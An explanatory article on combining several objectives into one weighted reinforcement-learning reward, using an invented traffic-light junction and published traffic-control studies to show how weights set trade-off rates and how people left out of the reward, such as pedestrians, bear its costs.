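# Weighting competing costs in a scalar reward, and the risk to people the reward leaves out

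## What is a scalar reward, and why are several objectives added into one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. Engineers have applied it to games, robots, lifts, power networks, traffic lights and language models. After each action, the program receives a reward, a number that is higher when things went better. The reward is usually scalar, meaning that it is one number rather than a list. The people who build such systems usually care about several things at once, so they have to combine those concerns into one number. They commonly do this by scoring each concern, multiplying each score by a weight and adding the results. When the concerns affect different people, the weights determine how much of one person's loss the system will accept for another person's gain.

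### Policy, reward and return

In an invented example, a controller runs the traffic lights at a junction where two roads meet and pedestrians cross. Every few seconds it reads its sensors (how many cars are queuing on each road, which light is green, how long it has been green) and either leaves the lights alone or switches them. A policy is the rule for choosing an action in each situation. "Switch once five cars are waiting on the side road" would be a crude policy. A trained policy is more often a neural network, which also maps each situation to an action.

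After each action the controller receives a reward. The return is the sum of the rewards over one run of the task, which at the junction can be one day:

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Here G is the return, r₁ is the reward after the first step, and r_T is the reward after the last. (In tasks that never end, designers multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1, so that the sum stays finite. A single day needs no such factor.)

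Traffic varies by chance, so the same policy earns different returns on different days. Training therefore aims for the highest expected return, which is the average over all the days that might occur. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes many learning algorithms as a loop. The algorithm estimates a policy's expected return from experience, uses the estimate to pick a better policy, and repeats. The designer's intentions enter this loop only through the reward, so even a flawless search for the highest expected return can produce a bad traffic light if the reward is a bad measure of what people want from one.

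### Why the algorithms need one number

To pick the better of two policies, an algorithm has to rank them. If the controller kept separate scores for fuel and delay, one policy might burn less fuel than another but hold drivers up longer, and then neither would rank higher. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, call this a partial ordering, because the scores alone rank some pairs of policies but not others. To rank every pair, somebody must supply a rule that turns the scores into a single number. Roijers and colleagues call this rule a scalarization function, and Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, call it a utility function.

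A more technical reason is that standard algorithms evaluate each action before the run ends. They use the Bellman equation, in which the value of a situation equals the reward expected now plus the value of whatever situation comes next. Roijers and colleagues point out that this equation presupposes that the return is a sum of rewards. So there has to be a single number at every step, and these numbers have to add up to what the designer cares about over the whole run.

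A weighted sum meets both demands. At each step t the reward is

r_t = w₁x₁,t + w₂x₂,t + … + wₙxₙ,t

An objective is an outcome the designer wants more or less of, measured separately from the others, and n is the number of objectives. The amount of objective 1 at step t is x₁,t, the amount of objective 2 is x₂,t, and so on. Costs enter with a minus sign, so a higher value is always better. The weights w₁ to wₙ are fixed numbers that determine how much one unit of each objective adds to the reward. This construction is also called linear scalarization.

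A weighted sum fits standard algorithms well because multiplying by a fixed number and adding can be done in either order. Weighting the objectives at every step and adding up the results over the day gives the same total as adding up each objective over the day and then weighting the totals. The same holds for averages over many days. A designer can therefore think about daily totals while the controller learns from step-by-step numbers, and Roijers and colleagues conclude that any standard method for single rewards will solve the resulting problem. Other rules lack this property. For example, a penalty on the square of the day's total delay can't be calculated by squaring the delay at each step and adding the results.

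Adding objectives into one number is convenient, but researchers disagree about whether one number is always enough. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number. David Silver, Sutton and two colleagues argued in 2021 that a scalar reward can represent, among other things, weighted combinations of objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) replies directly to them and contests their preference for scalar methods as the general solution. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) cites a proof that rewards with several dimensions can express strictly more than scalar ones. The disagreement is over goals that no weighted sum can represent, not over the arithmetic above.

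### The reward at the junction

At the junction the designer has thought about drivers and chosen this reward:

reward = −(F + 0.5 D)

F is the cost of drivers' fuel and of wear on their vehicles, in dollars. D is drivers' delay in minutes, added up over all of them. Both are costs, hence the minus sign: the controller earns the highest return by keeping the weighted total of the two as low as it can. The weight on F is 1 and the weight on D is 0.5. (Roijers and colleagues require weights that sum to 1. Dividing both by 1.5 would meet that convention, and the ranking of policies would stay as it was.)

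People on foot also use the junction. Let W be the minutes that pedestrians spend waiting at the kerb. W does not appear in the reward, but writing it in changes nothing so long as its weight is zero:

reward = −(1 × F + 0.5 × D + 0 × W)

The two formulas give the same number at every step, so they define the same training problem. Two policies that serve drivers equally well get the same reward, even if one keeps pedestrians waiting three times as long. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, says that leaving an outcome out "implicitly expresses indifference" to it, a phrase Knox and colleagues repeat. Adding a sensor would not help by itself. The controller may well detect that someone has pressed the crossing button, but the reward does not depend on how long that person waits.

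The example is invented, but some published rewards follow the same pattern. *Adaptive traffic signal control optimization using a novel road partition* (2026) trains a traffic-light controller with the reward −0.7 × waiting time + 0.2 × speed − 0.1 × fuel consumption. It presents these quantities as indicators of congestion "from the driver's perspective", and the formula has no term for pedestrians. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026) does count them. Its reward is minus the number of travellers delayed at the junctions, including people waiting to cross and the occupants of cars and buses. *Spatio-temporal dual-stage hypergraph MARL for human-centric multimodal corridor traffic signal control* (2026) describes both kinds of reward in earlier research, including one with six factors, among them pedestrians' waiting time. The method therefore doesn't require designers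 to leave pedestrians out; they choose to, knowingly or not.

### What to include, how to measure it, how much it counts

A formula such as −(F + 0.5 D) combines the results of three decisions, and people can easily argue about the 0.5 when the problem is elsewhere. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) separates the three decisions into steps.

The designer first decides which objectives to include. Shi and Knox suggest listing everything that comes to mind, then asking why each item matters until there is no deeper reason to find. For example, a driver wants to avoid traffic and roadworks to keep the trip short, and wants to avoid tolls and choose fuel-efficient routes to save money.

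This step is harder when a system has many stakeholders, meaning people or groups whose interests its behaviour affects. For a self-driving car, Knox and colleagues list progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear and the passenger's experience, as well as effects on people in other vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists, the authority that maintains the road, and the climate. The possible stakeholders include passengers, taxi companies, regulators and residents of the street, and Knox and colleagues expect the weight given to each to differ between manufacturers and between regions. If a system is supposed to serve a diverse set of stakeholders, Vamplew and colleagues require its objectives to cover every aspect of the problem that any stakeholder considers relevant. The junction's reward does not meet this standard if even one pedestrian objects to waiting.

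Each objective must then be measured. A short trip is easy to measure in seconds, but most objectives are harder. Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration or jerk (a sudden change in acceleration) as a measurable stand-in for collisions, but this is loose at best, since a car that brakes hard to avoid hitting someone would also score badly. Even progress to the destination is hard to measure well. Knox and colleagues consider using the share of the route completed, and compare two ride services. One always drops its passengers exactly halfway. The other takes them the whole way half the time and otherwise cancels before setting off. Both average half the route, so the measure rates them equally, although Knox and colleagues would much rather have the second for their own commute. Changing the weight on progress would not fix this, because both services score the same on it.

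The weights are chosen after the measurements and depend on them. For example, the driver-centred traffic-light reward rescales each quantity before weighting it. The paper's text gives the divisor for fuel consumption as 50 millilitres, but the printed formula uses 100. The weight is 0.1 in either case, but with the larger divisor, 50 millilitres of fuel lowers the reward by half as much.

A zero weight on W could come from any of these decisions. Perhaps nobody thought of pedestrians, or the junction has no camera that can count them, or the designer measured their waiting and judged that it should not matter. The trained controller would behave identically in all three cases, but the first calls for consultation, the second for a camera, and the third for an argument about whether the judgement was right.

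### Objectives and shaping terms

Some terms in published rewards describe behaviour that nobody wants for its own sake and are included only to speed up learning. If a car is rewarded only on arrival and never arrives early in training, it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add small rewards, called shaping terms, for behaviour along the way that looks promising. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reward design as an attempt to improve the information content of the feedback. That aim is legitimate, but it is different from stating what people want, and the same number has to serve both purposes.

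In the driving research that Knox and colleagues reviewed, shaping terms reward cars for keeping to the middle of the lane or penalise them for changing lanes. Staying in lane and near its middle is sensible most of the time, but a penalty on changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In one racing game, the reward encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the track, and its designers acknowledged that this was partly why the trained cars missed the best racing line.

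Some hints are harmless. Suppose the junction's designer adds a bonus equal to any fall in the number of queuing cars since the previous step, and a penalty equal to any rise. Over a day the intermediate values cancel, leaving the number of queuing cars at the start minus the number at the end. If the roads are empty at both times, the total is zero under every policy, so the best policy stays the same. Knox and colleagues call this guarantee policy invariance. If the designer kept the bonus but dropped the penalty, a controller could earn reward by repeatedly letting queues build up and then releasing them.

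It is less clear than it was that designers need such hints. *CaRL* (2025) reports that simple driving rewards had earlier worked only on roads without other traffic, so later designs added up separate terms for speed, orientation, position and comfort. Its own system earns reward only for completing the route, and earns less while the car breaks a rule such as the speed limit. It outperformed a well-known system with a many-term reward once training used much larger batches of experience. This evidence comes from simulated driving and may not carry over to tasks where success is rarer.

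Drivers want to use less fuel and have less delay, so a policy that accepts more of one for less of the other may be a real improvement, and the weights determine when it is. Knox and colleagues observe that this is not true of a shaping term, because a system can collect more of it while everything people care about gets worse. People can challenge the 0.5 on delay at the junction as somebody's judgment of how much drivers' time matters, but it would make little sense to ask whether a 0.5 on staying near the middle of the lane is fair, since that weight would be a setting for the learning process.

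## What does a factor of 0.5 on delay mean?

In the reward −(F + 0.5 D), F is the cost of fuel and wear in dollars and D is the delay in minutes. An extra minute of delay lowers the reward by 0.5, as does an extra 50 cents of fuel and wear, so the controller will spend up to 50 cents to save one minute of delay. Sixty minutes at 50 cents each come to $30, so the factor of 0.5 values drivers' time at $30 an hour, even if the designer never considered an hourly rate.

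### Weights as prices

Roijers and colleagues use a mining example to explain weights. Each objective is the number of kilos of one mineral, each weight is that mineral's price per kilo, and the weighted sum is the market value of everything mined. The mine's owner can look up the prices. Minutes of delay at a traffic light have no market price, so the junction's designer has to choose one, although some governments publish official values of travel time.

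The price of delay in terms of fuel, or the trade-off rate, is the weight on delay divided by the weight on fuel. At the junction this is 0.5 / 1, or 50 cents a minute. The rate depends on the units. If an engineer installs a sensor that logs delay in seconds and leaves the factor at 0.5, each second of delay costs 50 cents, which is $30 a minute or $1,800 for an hour of drivers' time. To keep the old price, the engineer would have to change the factor to 0.5 / 60, or about 0.0083. This mistake is easy to miss because the formula is still −(F + 0.5 D).

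Multiplying every weight by ten gives −(10 F + 5 D), but a minute still trades for 50 cents because only the ratios of the weights matter. The instructions in *SUN* (2026), a robot-training system that adjusts reward weights automatically, include the rule that weights of 1 and 2 express the same preference as weights of 2 and 4.

However, some learning algorithms add their own term to the reward, often an entropy bonus, which rewards the system for varying its actions. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, note that a larger coefficient on such a term can pull the result further from the original objective. The bonus is in effect another weighted term, so its ratio to the others matters too. If the designer multiplies the junction's weights by ten but leaves the bonus alone, the bonus has only a tenth of its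 former influence.

### Switching points

Suppose the junction has only two possible plans. Plan X keeps the main road on green for long stretches, so few cars stop and start, but drivers on the side road wait. Plan Y switches more often, which saves time but burns more fuel.

| Plan | F (dollars) | D (minutes) | Cost at weight 0.3 | Cost at 0.4 | Cost at 0.5 | Cost at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
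| X | 40 | 100 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 140 |
| Y | 60 | 50 | 75 | 80 | 85 | 110 |

Plan Y costs $20 more in fuel and saves 50 minutes, so it buys time at 40 cents a minute, or $24 an hour. If the reward values a minute at more than 40 cents, Y wins. If it values a minute at less, X wins. (Pedestrians may wait much longer under one plan than the other, but their waiting enters neither total.)

The weight therefore changes the controller's choice only when it crosses 0.4. Raising it from 0.39 to 0.41 halves the delay, but doubling it from 0.5 to 1.0 has no effect because Y was already the better plan. A third plan with $96 of fuel and 20 minutes of delay would add another switching point at 1.2, since it saves 30 more minutes than Y for $36 more. The controller would then follow plan Y at every weight between 0.4 and 1.2. An observer who saw it follow Y could infer only that the designer had valued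 drivers' time at between $24 and $72 an hour.

Real controllers choose among far more than three policies, so switching points can lie close together, but the pattern is the same. If you plot each policy's total cost against the weight on delay, you get a straight line whose slope is that policy's delay. The best policy at any weight is the one with the lowest line, and the switching points are where two of these lowest lines cross. The two policies have equal total costs at a crossing, so the best available score changes gradually even where the behaviour changes abruptly.

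*A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (2019) warns that small differences in weights can produce dramatically different results, and that there was no principled way to choose the weights. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026), by contrast, points out that nearby weights can lead to policies with similar results, so training a policy for every weight may be wasteful. These claims can both be true of the same system, depending on whether a switching point lies between the two weights being compared.

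Raising a weight does guarantee something. Suppose policy P is best at weight w, and policy Q is best at a higher weight w′. Then

F_P + w D_P ≤ F_Q + w D_Q

F_Q + w′ D_Q ≤ F_P + w′ D_P

Adding the two lines and cancelling leaves (w′ − w)(D_Q − D_P) ≤ 0. Since w′ is larger than w, Q cannot have more delay than P. A higher weight on delay therefore never increases delay, provided training finds the best policy each time. The inequality doesn't determine how much delay will fall. It could fall by half or not at all. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) similarly point out that a designer who wants twice the output from a power station can't get it simply by doubling the reward for output.

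An experiment with buses shows how unevenly delays can respond to a change in weight. Adam and Schmidtner (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority*, trained traffic-light controllers whose operators can adjust a bus weight between 0 and 1 without retraining. They tested eleven settings at simulated junctions. At one in New York, raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.7 cut the average bus delay from 16.6 to 11.3 seconds and added about 2 seconds for other vehicles. At one in Chicago, raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 cut bus delay from 36.4 to 30.7 seconds and added about 1 second for other vehicles. Raising it further to 0.7 produced no measurable gain for buses (32.9 seconds, well within the noise), but added another 7 seconds for other vehicles on average and 24 seconds for the worst-delayed tenth of them.

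Switching points alone can't explain the Chicago result. If buses really gained nothing, the policy at 0.7 was worse than the one at 0.5, and a perfect learner would have kept the policy from 0.5. Either a small gain for buses is hidden in the noise or the training fell short of the best policy. A designer who changes a weight and looks at the result sees both effects at once.

### What else changes a term's influence

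The number in front of a term is only part of what determines its influence. Designers often rescale objectives before weighting them, which is called normalisation. Suppose the junction's designer divides F by $200 and D by 1,000 minutes, the largest values expected, and gives both a weight of 1. This looks even-handed, but it prices a minute at 200 / 1,000 of a dollar, which is 20 cents, and plan X wins. If the designer had expected at most 400 minutes of delay, the same equal weights would have priced a minute at 50 cents, and plan Y would have won. In general,

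trade-off rate = (w_D / s_D) ÷ (w_F / s_F)

where w_D and w_F are the weights and s_D and s_F are the divisors. A divisor is therefore part of the price. *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* (2026) proves that the direction in which a weighted sum pushes learning depends on the objectives' relative magnitudes, which it calls arbitrary. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) had already proposed a way of expressing preferences that does not depend on the scale of the rewards, because practitioners find it hard to choose weights across different units.

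How often a term applies also matters. A $5 penalty for an event that happens twice a day adds up to $10 a day, while a one-cent penalty for every four-second step in which some car is waiting can reach $216, since a day has 21,600 such steps. *Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this kind of effect on a flying robot with a hooking task. The hooking rewards had weights totaling 0.6, and a penalty discouraged abrupt changes of action. When the penalty applied to every change, the robot succeeded only at a penalty weight of 0.02, because at 0.2 and 2.0 the penalty outweighed the task rewards. When the penalty applied only to changes above a threshold, the robot succeeded at all three weights.

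Rare events also give the learning algorithm little to learn from. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) notes that a penalty on every step provides a learning signal at every step. Buses made up only 0.35% of vehicles in Adam and Schmidtner's default traffic, so they added more buses for training. The added buses didn't change what the bus weight meant, but without them the controller would have had few chances to learn from it.

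A term's influence on the decision depends on how much its weighted value varies across the available policies, so a large term can have no influence. If the lights use $500 of electricity a day under every policy, adding that cost makes electricity the largest term in the reward but changes no decision. Compared with X, Y costs $20 more in fuel but saves $25 in weighted delay, so its reward is $5 higher.

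Variation that no policy controls doesn't change which policy is best, but it can make that policy hard for the algorithm to find. *OracleTSC* (2026) found that when the reward is the length of the queue, changes in arriving traffic can shift the reward by large amounts that no single signal decision caused. An easy objective can also cause problems. According to *GDPO* (2026), a system trained on several rewards often concentrates on one that is much easier than the others, whatever the weights.

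Terms may also overlap. Adam and Schmidtner's reward puts weight w on bus delay and 1 − w on the delay of all vehicles, buses included. Leaving aside an extra penalty for very long waits, the total cost is

w × bus delay + (1 − w) × (bus delay + other delay) = bus delay + (1 − w) × other delay

At a setting of 0.5, a second of delay to a bus counts twice as much as a second of delay to a car. At 0.7 it counts 3.3 times as much, and at 0.9 ten times. There may be good reasons for this, since a bus carries more people, but an operator who reads the setting as a share would misjudge the trade-off, for example by taking 0.5 to mean equal treatment.

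Finally, many algorithms discount later rewards, so the weights apply to discounted sums. Suppose the junction's controller acts every four seconds and uses a discount factor of 0.9 per step. A minute of delay that occurs one minute from now is 15 steps away, so it counts for 0.9¹⁵, or about a fifth, of its stated price. The controller would spend only about 10 cents of fuel now to prevent it. Adam and Schmidtner used a factor of 0.975 for their adjustable controller and 0.99 for the fixed-weight controllers they compared it with. With one decision every four seconds, a penalty one minute away keeps 68% of its value under the first factor and 86% under the second, so the same bus weight doesn't put quite the same value on bus delay in both.

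Discounting can take the place of an objective that nobody wrote down. Hayes and colleagues describe a study of a clutch that had to engage both quickly and smoothly. A single discounted reward captured both aims implicitly and worked acceptably. A later study treated speed and smoothness as separate objectives, tried several ways of combining them and found better policies.

### The car that learned to do nothing

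If the weights on effort are high enough relative to the weight on getting the job done, the best policy is to make no effort. Nguyen (2018) saw this in a standard test problem in *A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*. A car sits in a valley and must get out over the hill on the right. Its engine is too weak to climb straight up, so it has to reverse up the left slope first to gain speed. At each step the system accelerates forwards, accelerates backwards or leaves the throttle at zero. It loses 1 point for every step, 1 for every backward acceleration and 1 for every forward acceleration. A run ends when the car escapes or after 100 steps.

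Nguyen trained the system with six sets of weights, and with three of them it learned to always leave the throttle at zero. The car stayed in the valley and incurred no penalty for accelerating. Nguyen concludes that this may happen when the weight on time is too low. But that weight was zero in all three failing cases, and 0.5 or 1 in the other three. The experiment therefore shows what happens when time is left out, but not how small a positive weight would have to be to cause the same failure.

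A positive weight on time can still be too low. Suppose an escape takes 60 steps, 50 of them with the engine on, and that both kinds of acceleration have the same weight. Escaping saves 40 steps but takes 50 accelerations, so it is worthwhile only if the weight on time is more than 1.25 times the weight on acceleration. If time and acceleration have equal weights, the car should stay put. Discounting raises the ratio needed, because the engine penalties come early and the saved steps come at the end.

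*RLVP* (2026) reports the same problem. When its training penalized breaking rules but gave no reward for completing the task, success fell to zero in every repetition. It recommends letting the reward for the outcome drive the learning and using penalties only to steer how the system gets there. A traffic light can't avoid penalties by doing nothing, since cars keep arriving. But if delay had a low enough weight, the controller could still get the highest reward by leaving a few drivers on the side road waiting for a very long time.

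### Tuning one weight at a time

Designers often find weights by trial and error. They train a system, look at what it does, adjust the reward and train again. Hayes and colleagues call this a "semi-blind manual process", because the designer sees results for only the few weightings they try.

Ju and Cheng (2026), in *ML-Based Hierarchical Prediction for Practical Energy Scheduling in Dynamic NTN-WPT Systems*, followed a more orderly version. They simulated three satellites beaming power to twelve devices on or near the ground, and defined six indicators: energy efficiency, the share of tasks completed, fairness between devices, flat batteries, wasted energy and waiting time. To choose the weights, they varied each one while holding the others at provisional values, and picked a candidate value for it. Raising the weight on completed tasks, for instance, increased completion and shortened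 waiting, while efficiency changed only modestly. They then tested the candidates together before settling on the final values.

Those final values run from 5.635 trillion for efficiency down to 0.00865 for waiting time, a range that mostly reflects units. Measured efficiency is around 0.0000000000002, so the weighted term comes to about 1.2, against roughly 0.3 for completed tasks. Comparing those totals overstates the influence of efficiency. Between two rival algorithms whose results Ju and Cheng report, the weighted gap is about 0.04 for efficiency and 0.03 for completion. (These gaps are rough, because they come from averages over whole runs and the training reward uses step-by-step values.) The penalty for each second of waiting can also change during training, because Ju and Cheng divide waiting time by a standard deviation that they keep re-estimating. If waiting times become less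 variable, the penalty per second rises even though the weight stays the same.

Varying one weight at a time is appealing because it takes few training runs. Suppose a reward has five weights, with five candidate values for each. The designer can fix one weight, since only ratios matter, but trying every combination of the other four would still take 625 runs. Varying those four one at a time from a common starting point takes 17.

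The drawback is that the effect of one weight depends on the others. Suppose the junction's reward also counts loud accelerations outside nearby homes, with 60 a day under plan X and 40 under plan Y. Let d be the weight on delay and n the weight on noise. Plan Y saves 50 minutes and 20 loud accelerations for $20, so it wins when

50 d + 20 n > 20

With both weights at 0.2, the left side is 14 and the controller chooses plan X. Raising only d to 0.3 makes the left side 19, and raising only n to 0.4 makes it 18, so the controller still chooses X in both cases. A designer who tested the changes separately would conclude that neither matters. But making both changes together brings the left side to 23, and the controller switches to plan Y.

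In the sweep for d, the switching point would be 0.32, but only because n happened to be 0.2. With n at 0.5, it would be 0.2. Each sweep measures a weight's effect at the provisional values of the others, and there is no particular reason to prefer those values. Ju and Cheng's joint evaluation guards against candidates that work badly together, but it can't recover a value that looked useless in its own sweep and so never became a candidate.

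The effect of a reward weight can depend on how the other terms are calculated. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) trained simulated people to press buttons, varying one reward weight at a time and repeating the tests under several formulas for physical effort. Bonus weights of 0.5 and 8 gave high success under every effort formula except one. Under that formula, a weight of 8 lowered the success rate, and with a weight of 0.5 the simulated person first touched the buttons from the side.

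Other designers search for weights jointly. *Sim2Signal* (2026), a set of benchmarks for traffic lights, includes two methods that do this. One trains with each objective alone, with pairs of objectives and with an even mixture of all, and keeps whichever does best in the target environment. The other fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to propose the next set of weights. Both can find combinations that separate sweeps would miss, but someone still has to define what counts as best.

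Ju and Cheng warn that a scheduler may keep serving the devices with good connections and starve the rest. Their sweep for completed tasks tracked completion, waiting time and efficiency, and those curves may not reveal this starvation. Their reward formula has a fairness term, but they list five final weights, none of them for fairness.

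## How do the weights decide who bears the cost?

Under −(F + 0.5 D), drivers pay for the fuel and drivers get the time, although the driver who burns extra fuel on the main road may not be the one who gets away sooner on the side road. Pedestrians' waiting time, W, belongs to other people altogether. Suppose the designer adds it with a weight v:

reward = −(F + 0.5 D + v W)

With v = 0.25, a pedestrian's minute counts half as much as a driver's, so the controller will keep a pedestrian at the kerb for up to two extra minutes to save one driver one minute. The pedestrian gets nothing in return. Someone weighing their own fuel against their own time might accept the trade-off rate, but when the objectives belong to different people, the rate determines how losses are shared between them, and the person who loses may not know it exists.

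The rule uses only totals, so ten pedestrians who wait one minute each add as much to W as one pedestrian who waits ten minutes. Protecting whoever is worst off requires a different kind of formula.

### Equal per minute, per group or per person

A designer who wants to be fair might set v to give equal weight to each minute, each group or each person, and these rules can lead to three different plans. Suppose 200 drivers and 20 pedestrians use the junction in an hour, and fuel costs the same whatever the controller does.

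| Plan | Wait per driver (minutes) | Wait per pedestrian (minutes) | Cost, equal per minute | Cost, equal per group | Cost, equal per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 8 | 360 | 9.0 | 20 |
| B | 1.2 | 4 | 320 | 5.2 | 47 |
| C | 2.0 | 2 | 440 | 4.0 | 200 |

The per-minute rule adds up everyone's waiting time, and plan B wins with the lowest total, 320 minutes. The per-group rule adds the average driver's wait to the average pedestrian's wait, and plan C wins. The per-person rule rescales each person's wait so that their best plan costs 0 and their worst costs 1, then adds the 220 results. This gives everyone the same amount at stake, and plan A wins because it is the favourite of all 200 drivers.

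A pedestrian's minute counts the same as a driver's under the per-minute rule. It counts ten times as much under the per-group rule, because the designer divides pedestrians' minutes by 20 and drivers' minutes by 200. It counts a sixth as much under the per-person rule, because a pedestrian's wait can vary by six minutes between plans and a driver's by only one.

The per-minute rule treats time as equally valuable whoever loses it, but small savings for many people can outweigh large losses for a few. The per-group rule prevents that, but it gives 20 people as much influence as 200, and its result depends on how the designer draws the groups. If main-road and side-road drivers count as separate groups, drivers get two thirds of the weight instead of half. The per-person rule stops anyone from dominating the total by having more to lose, but sometimes people really do have more to lose. If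 plan A kept pedestrians waiting 14 minutes instead of 8, the rule would count each of their minutes as a twelfth of a driver's minute, and plan A would still win.

Some rewards apply one of these rules without any visible weight. Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, used minus the number of queuing vehicles as the reward. A vehicle that waits for one time step adds one to the queue at that step, so adding up the queue over the whole run gives the total waiting time. With N vehicles, τ time steps and an average queue of q̄,

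average travel time = τ q̄ / N + (road length / free-flow speed)

The controller can't change the last term, so the shortest average queue also gives the shortest average journey. Zheng and colleagues recommend this reward partly because it avoids the awkward task of tuning weights. But it still gives each minute of a vehicle's time a weight of one, whether the vehicle is a car or a full bus, and each minute of a pedestrian's time a weight of zero.

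### Thirty rewards for a junction in Greater Manchester

*Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control* (Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton, 2020) included pedestrians in its simulation of a real junction in Greater Manchester with four arms and four pedestrian crossings. The simulation was calibrated with three and a half months of data from cameras at the site. At each decision, the controller could give green to the north–south road, the east–west road, or all four crossings at once. The third option stopped every vehicle, so serving pedestrians always delayed drivers.

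Every reward had the form

R = a Rᵛ + b Rᵖ, with a + b = 1

where Rᵛ scores how vehicles are doing and Rᵖ scores how pedestrians are doing. The scores came from five families of measures: queues, waiting time, delay, average speed and throughput (the number of vehicles or people who get through). Nine formulas ran with equal weights only. Seven others ran with equal weights, with b = 0.8 and with b = 0.95, which makes 30 rewards in all. At b = 0.8 a unit of the pedestrian score counts four times as much as a unit of the vehicle score, and at b = 0.95 it counts 19 times as much.

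For each reward, Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton trained ten copies of the controller, kept the one that did best against two conventional systems, and ran it 100 times at each of three traffic levels. The results therefore describe good training runs, not typical ones. These are the average waits in seconds for some of the rewards, at normal and peak traffic:

| Reward | Vehicles, normal | Pedestrians, normal | Vehicles, peak | Pedestrians, peak |
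|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, b = 0.5 | 6.4 | 849.5 | 8.6 | 849.5 |
| Delay, b = 0.8 | 8.4 | 46.8 | 11.5 | 78.9 |
| Delay, b = 0.95 | 7.9 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 30.3 |
| Waiting time, b = 0.5 | 7.8 | 41.1 | 14.7 | 110.3 |
| Waiting time, b = 0.8 | 8.2 | 28.8 | 14.9 | 54.3 |
| Waiting time, b = 0.95 | 8.3 | 19.0 | 16.5 | 19.2 |
| Throughput, b = 0.5 | 18.7 | 23.6 | 35.3 | 26.3 |
| Throughput, b = 0.8 | 35.5 | 52.0 | 47.6 | 65.9 |
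| Throughput, b = 0.95 | 26.3 | 101.1 | 56.4 | 131.0 |
| Queue length, b = 0.5 | 7.9 | 16.5 | 10.7 | 17.7 |
| Average speed, adjusted for demand, b = 0.5 | 8.2 | 15.4 | 10.9 | 15.6 |
| Conventional vehicle-actuated lights | 10.6 | 38.4 | 18.7 | 51.6 |

With weights of 0.5 on vehicle delay and 0.5 on pedestrian delay, which look even-handed in the formula, pedestrians waited more than 14 minutes on average. Each run lasted 30 minutes, so a pedestrian who arrived at a random moment and never got a green light would wait about 15 minutes for the run to end. The controller had evidently learned to leave pedestrians standing, and Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton report that it served them "rarely, if ever". Raising the pedestrian weight, b, to 0.95 cut their peak wait to half a minute and delayed the average vehicle by less than three seconds more.

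The two scores are sums over vehicles and over pedestrians, so if many more vehicles than pedestrians arrive, the vehicle score dominates. Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton report that the measures that needed hand-set weights were the ones most sensitive to the ratio of pedestrians to vehicles. The delay reward favours vehicles even more because they accumulate delay whenever they travel below the maximum speed, while pedestrians accumulate it only when standing still.

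Group size can't be the whole explanation, because queue length is also a sum and worked well with equal weights. Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton suggest that queues and speeds work better because they are measured at a single moment. Accumulated waiting, delay and throughput depend on how long the last green phase lasted, so the same decision can earn very different rewards. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment in the study tests it on its own.

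The average-speed rewards are designed to avoid hand-set weights. One version scores vehicles by their average speed as a share of the maximum, and pedestrians by their total waiting time divided by a "desirable maximum", capped at 1. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so the two groups get close to equal weight. (As printed, the formula adds the pedestrian score, which would reward the controller for keeping people waiting. The short waits suggest that the software subtracts it.) But somebody still has to choose the desirable maximum, which determines how much each second of waiting counts. Once total waiting reaches that maximum, further waiting doesn't affect the reward.

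A larger weight on pedestrians didn't always help them. When the reward used throughput, their normal wait rose from 24 seconds at b = 0.5 to 101 seconds at b = 0.95. Throughput counts how many people get across, and most people who arrive will cross eventually, so a heavy weight on it does little to reward letting them cross soon. With a version of the delay reward that also adjusts for demand, pedestrians' peak wait rose from 122 seconds at b = 0.8 to 181 seconds at b = 0.95. A perfect learner would not make the pedestrian score worse when its weight increased, so either the training fell short or the score doesn't track the average wait well.

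The best rewards also gave both groups shorter waits than the conventional lights. At peak, the demand-adjusted speed reward in the table cut the average wait from 18.7 to 10.9 seconds for vehicles and from 51.6 to 15.6 for pedestrians. It also beat the waiting-time reward at b = 0.95 for both groups. Here the choice of measure mattered more than the choice of weight. Weights determine who waits longer only after the controller has found the improvements that leave nobody worse off.

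These results come from one simulated junction and one learning algorithm, though Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton say that some of the controllers later ran the real lights there. Later studies have changed who sets the weight and whom the reward counts. Adam and Schmidtner let the operator adjust the weight given to buses. Over a whole day, the reward in *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* amounts to a per-minute rule that counts people instead of vehicles.

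### Who should choose?

Hayes and colleagues object to leaving the weights to engineers. An engineer who writes a weighted sum has to guess both what the people in charge want and how the system will respond to the weights. In their example, farmers downstream of a dam want water stored over the winter for irrigation, while people on the lake shore want the level kept low to avoid floods. A government should decide how much flood risk to accept for the sake of irrigation. If an engineer instead adjusts a penalty until the behaviour looks acceptable, the government may never learn that there was a choice.

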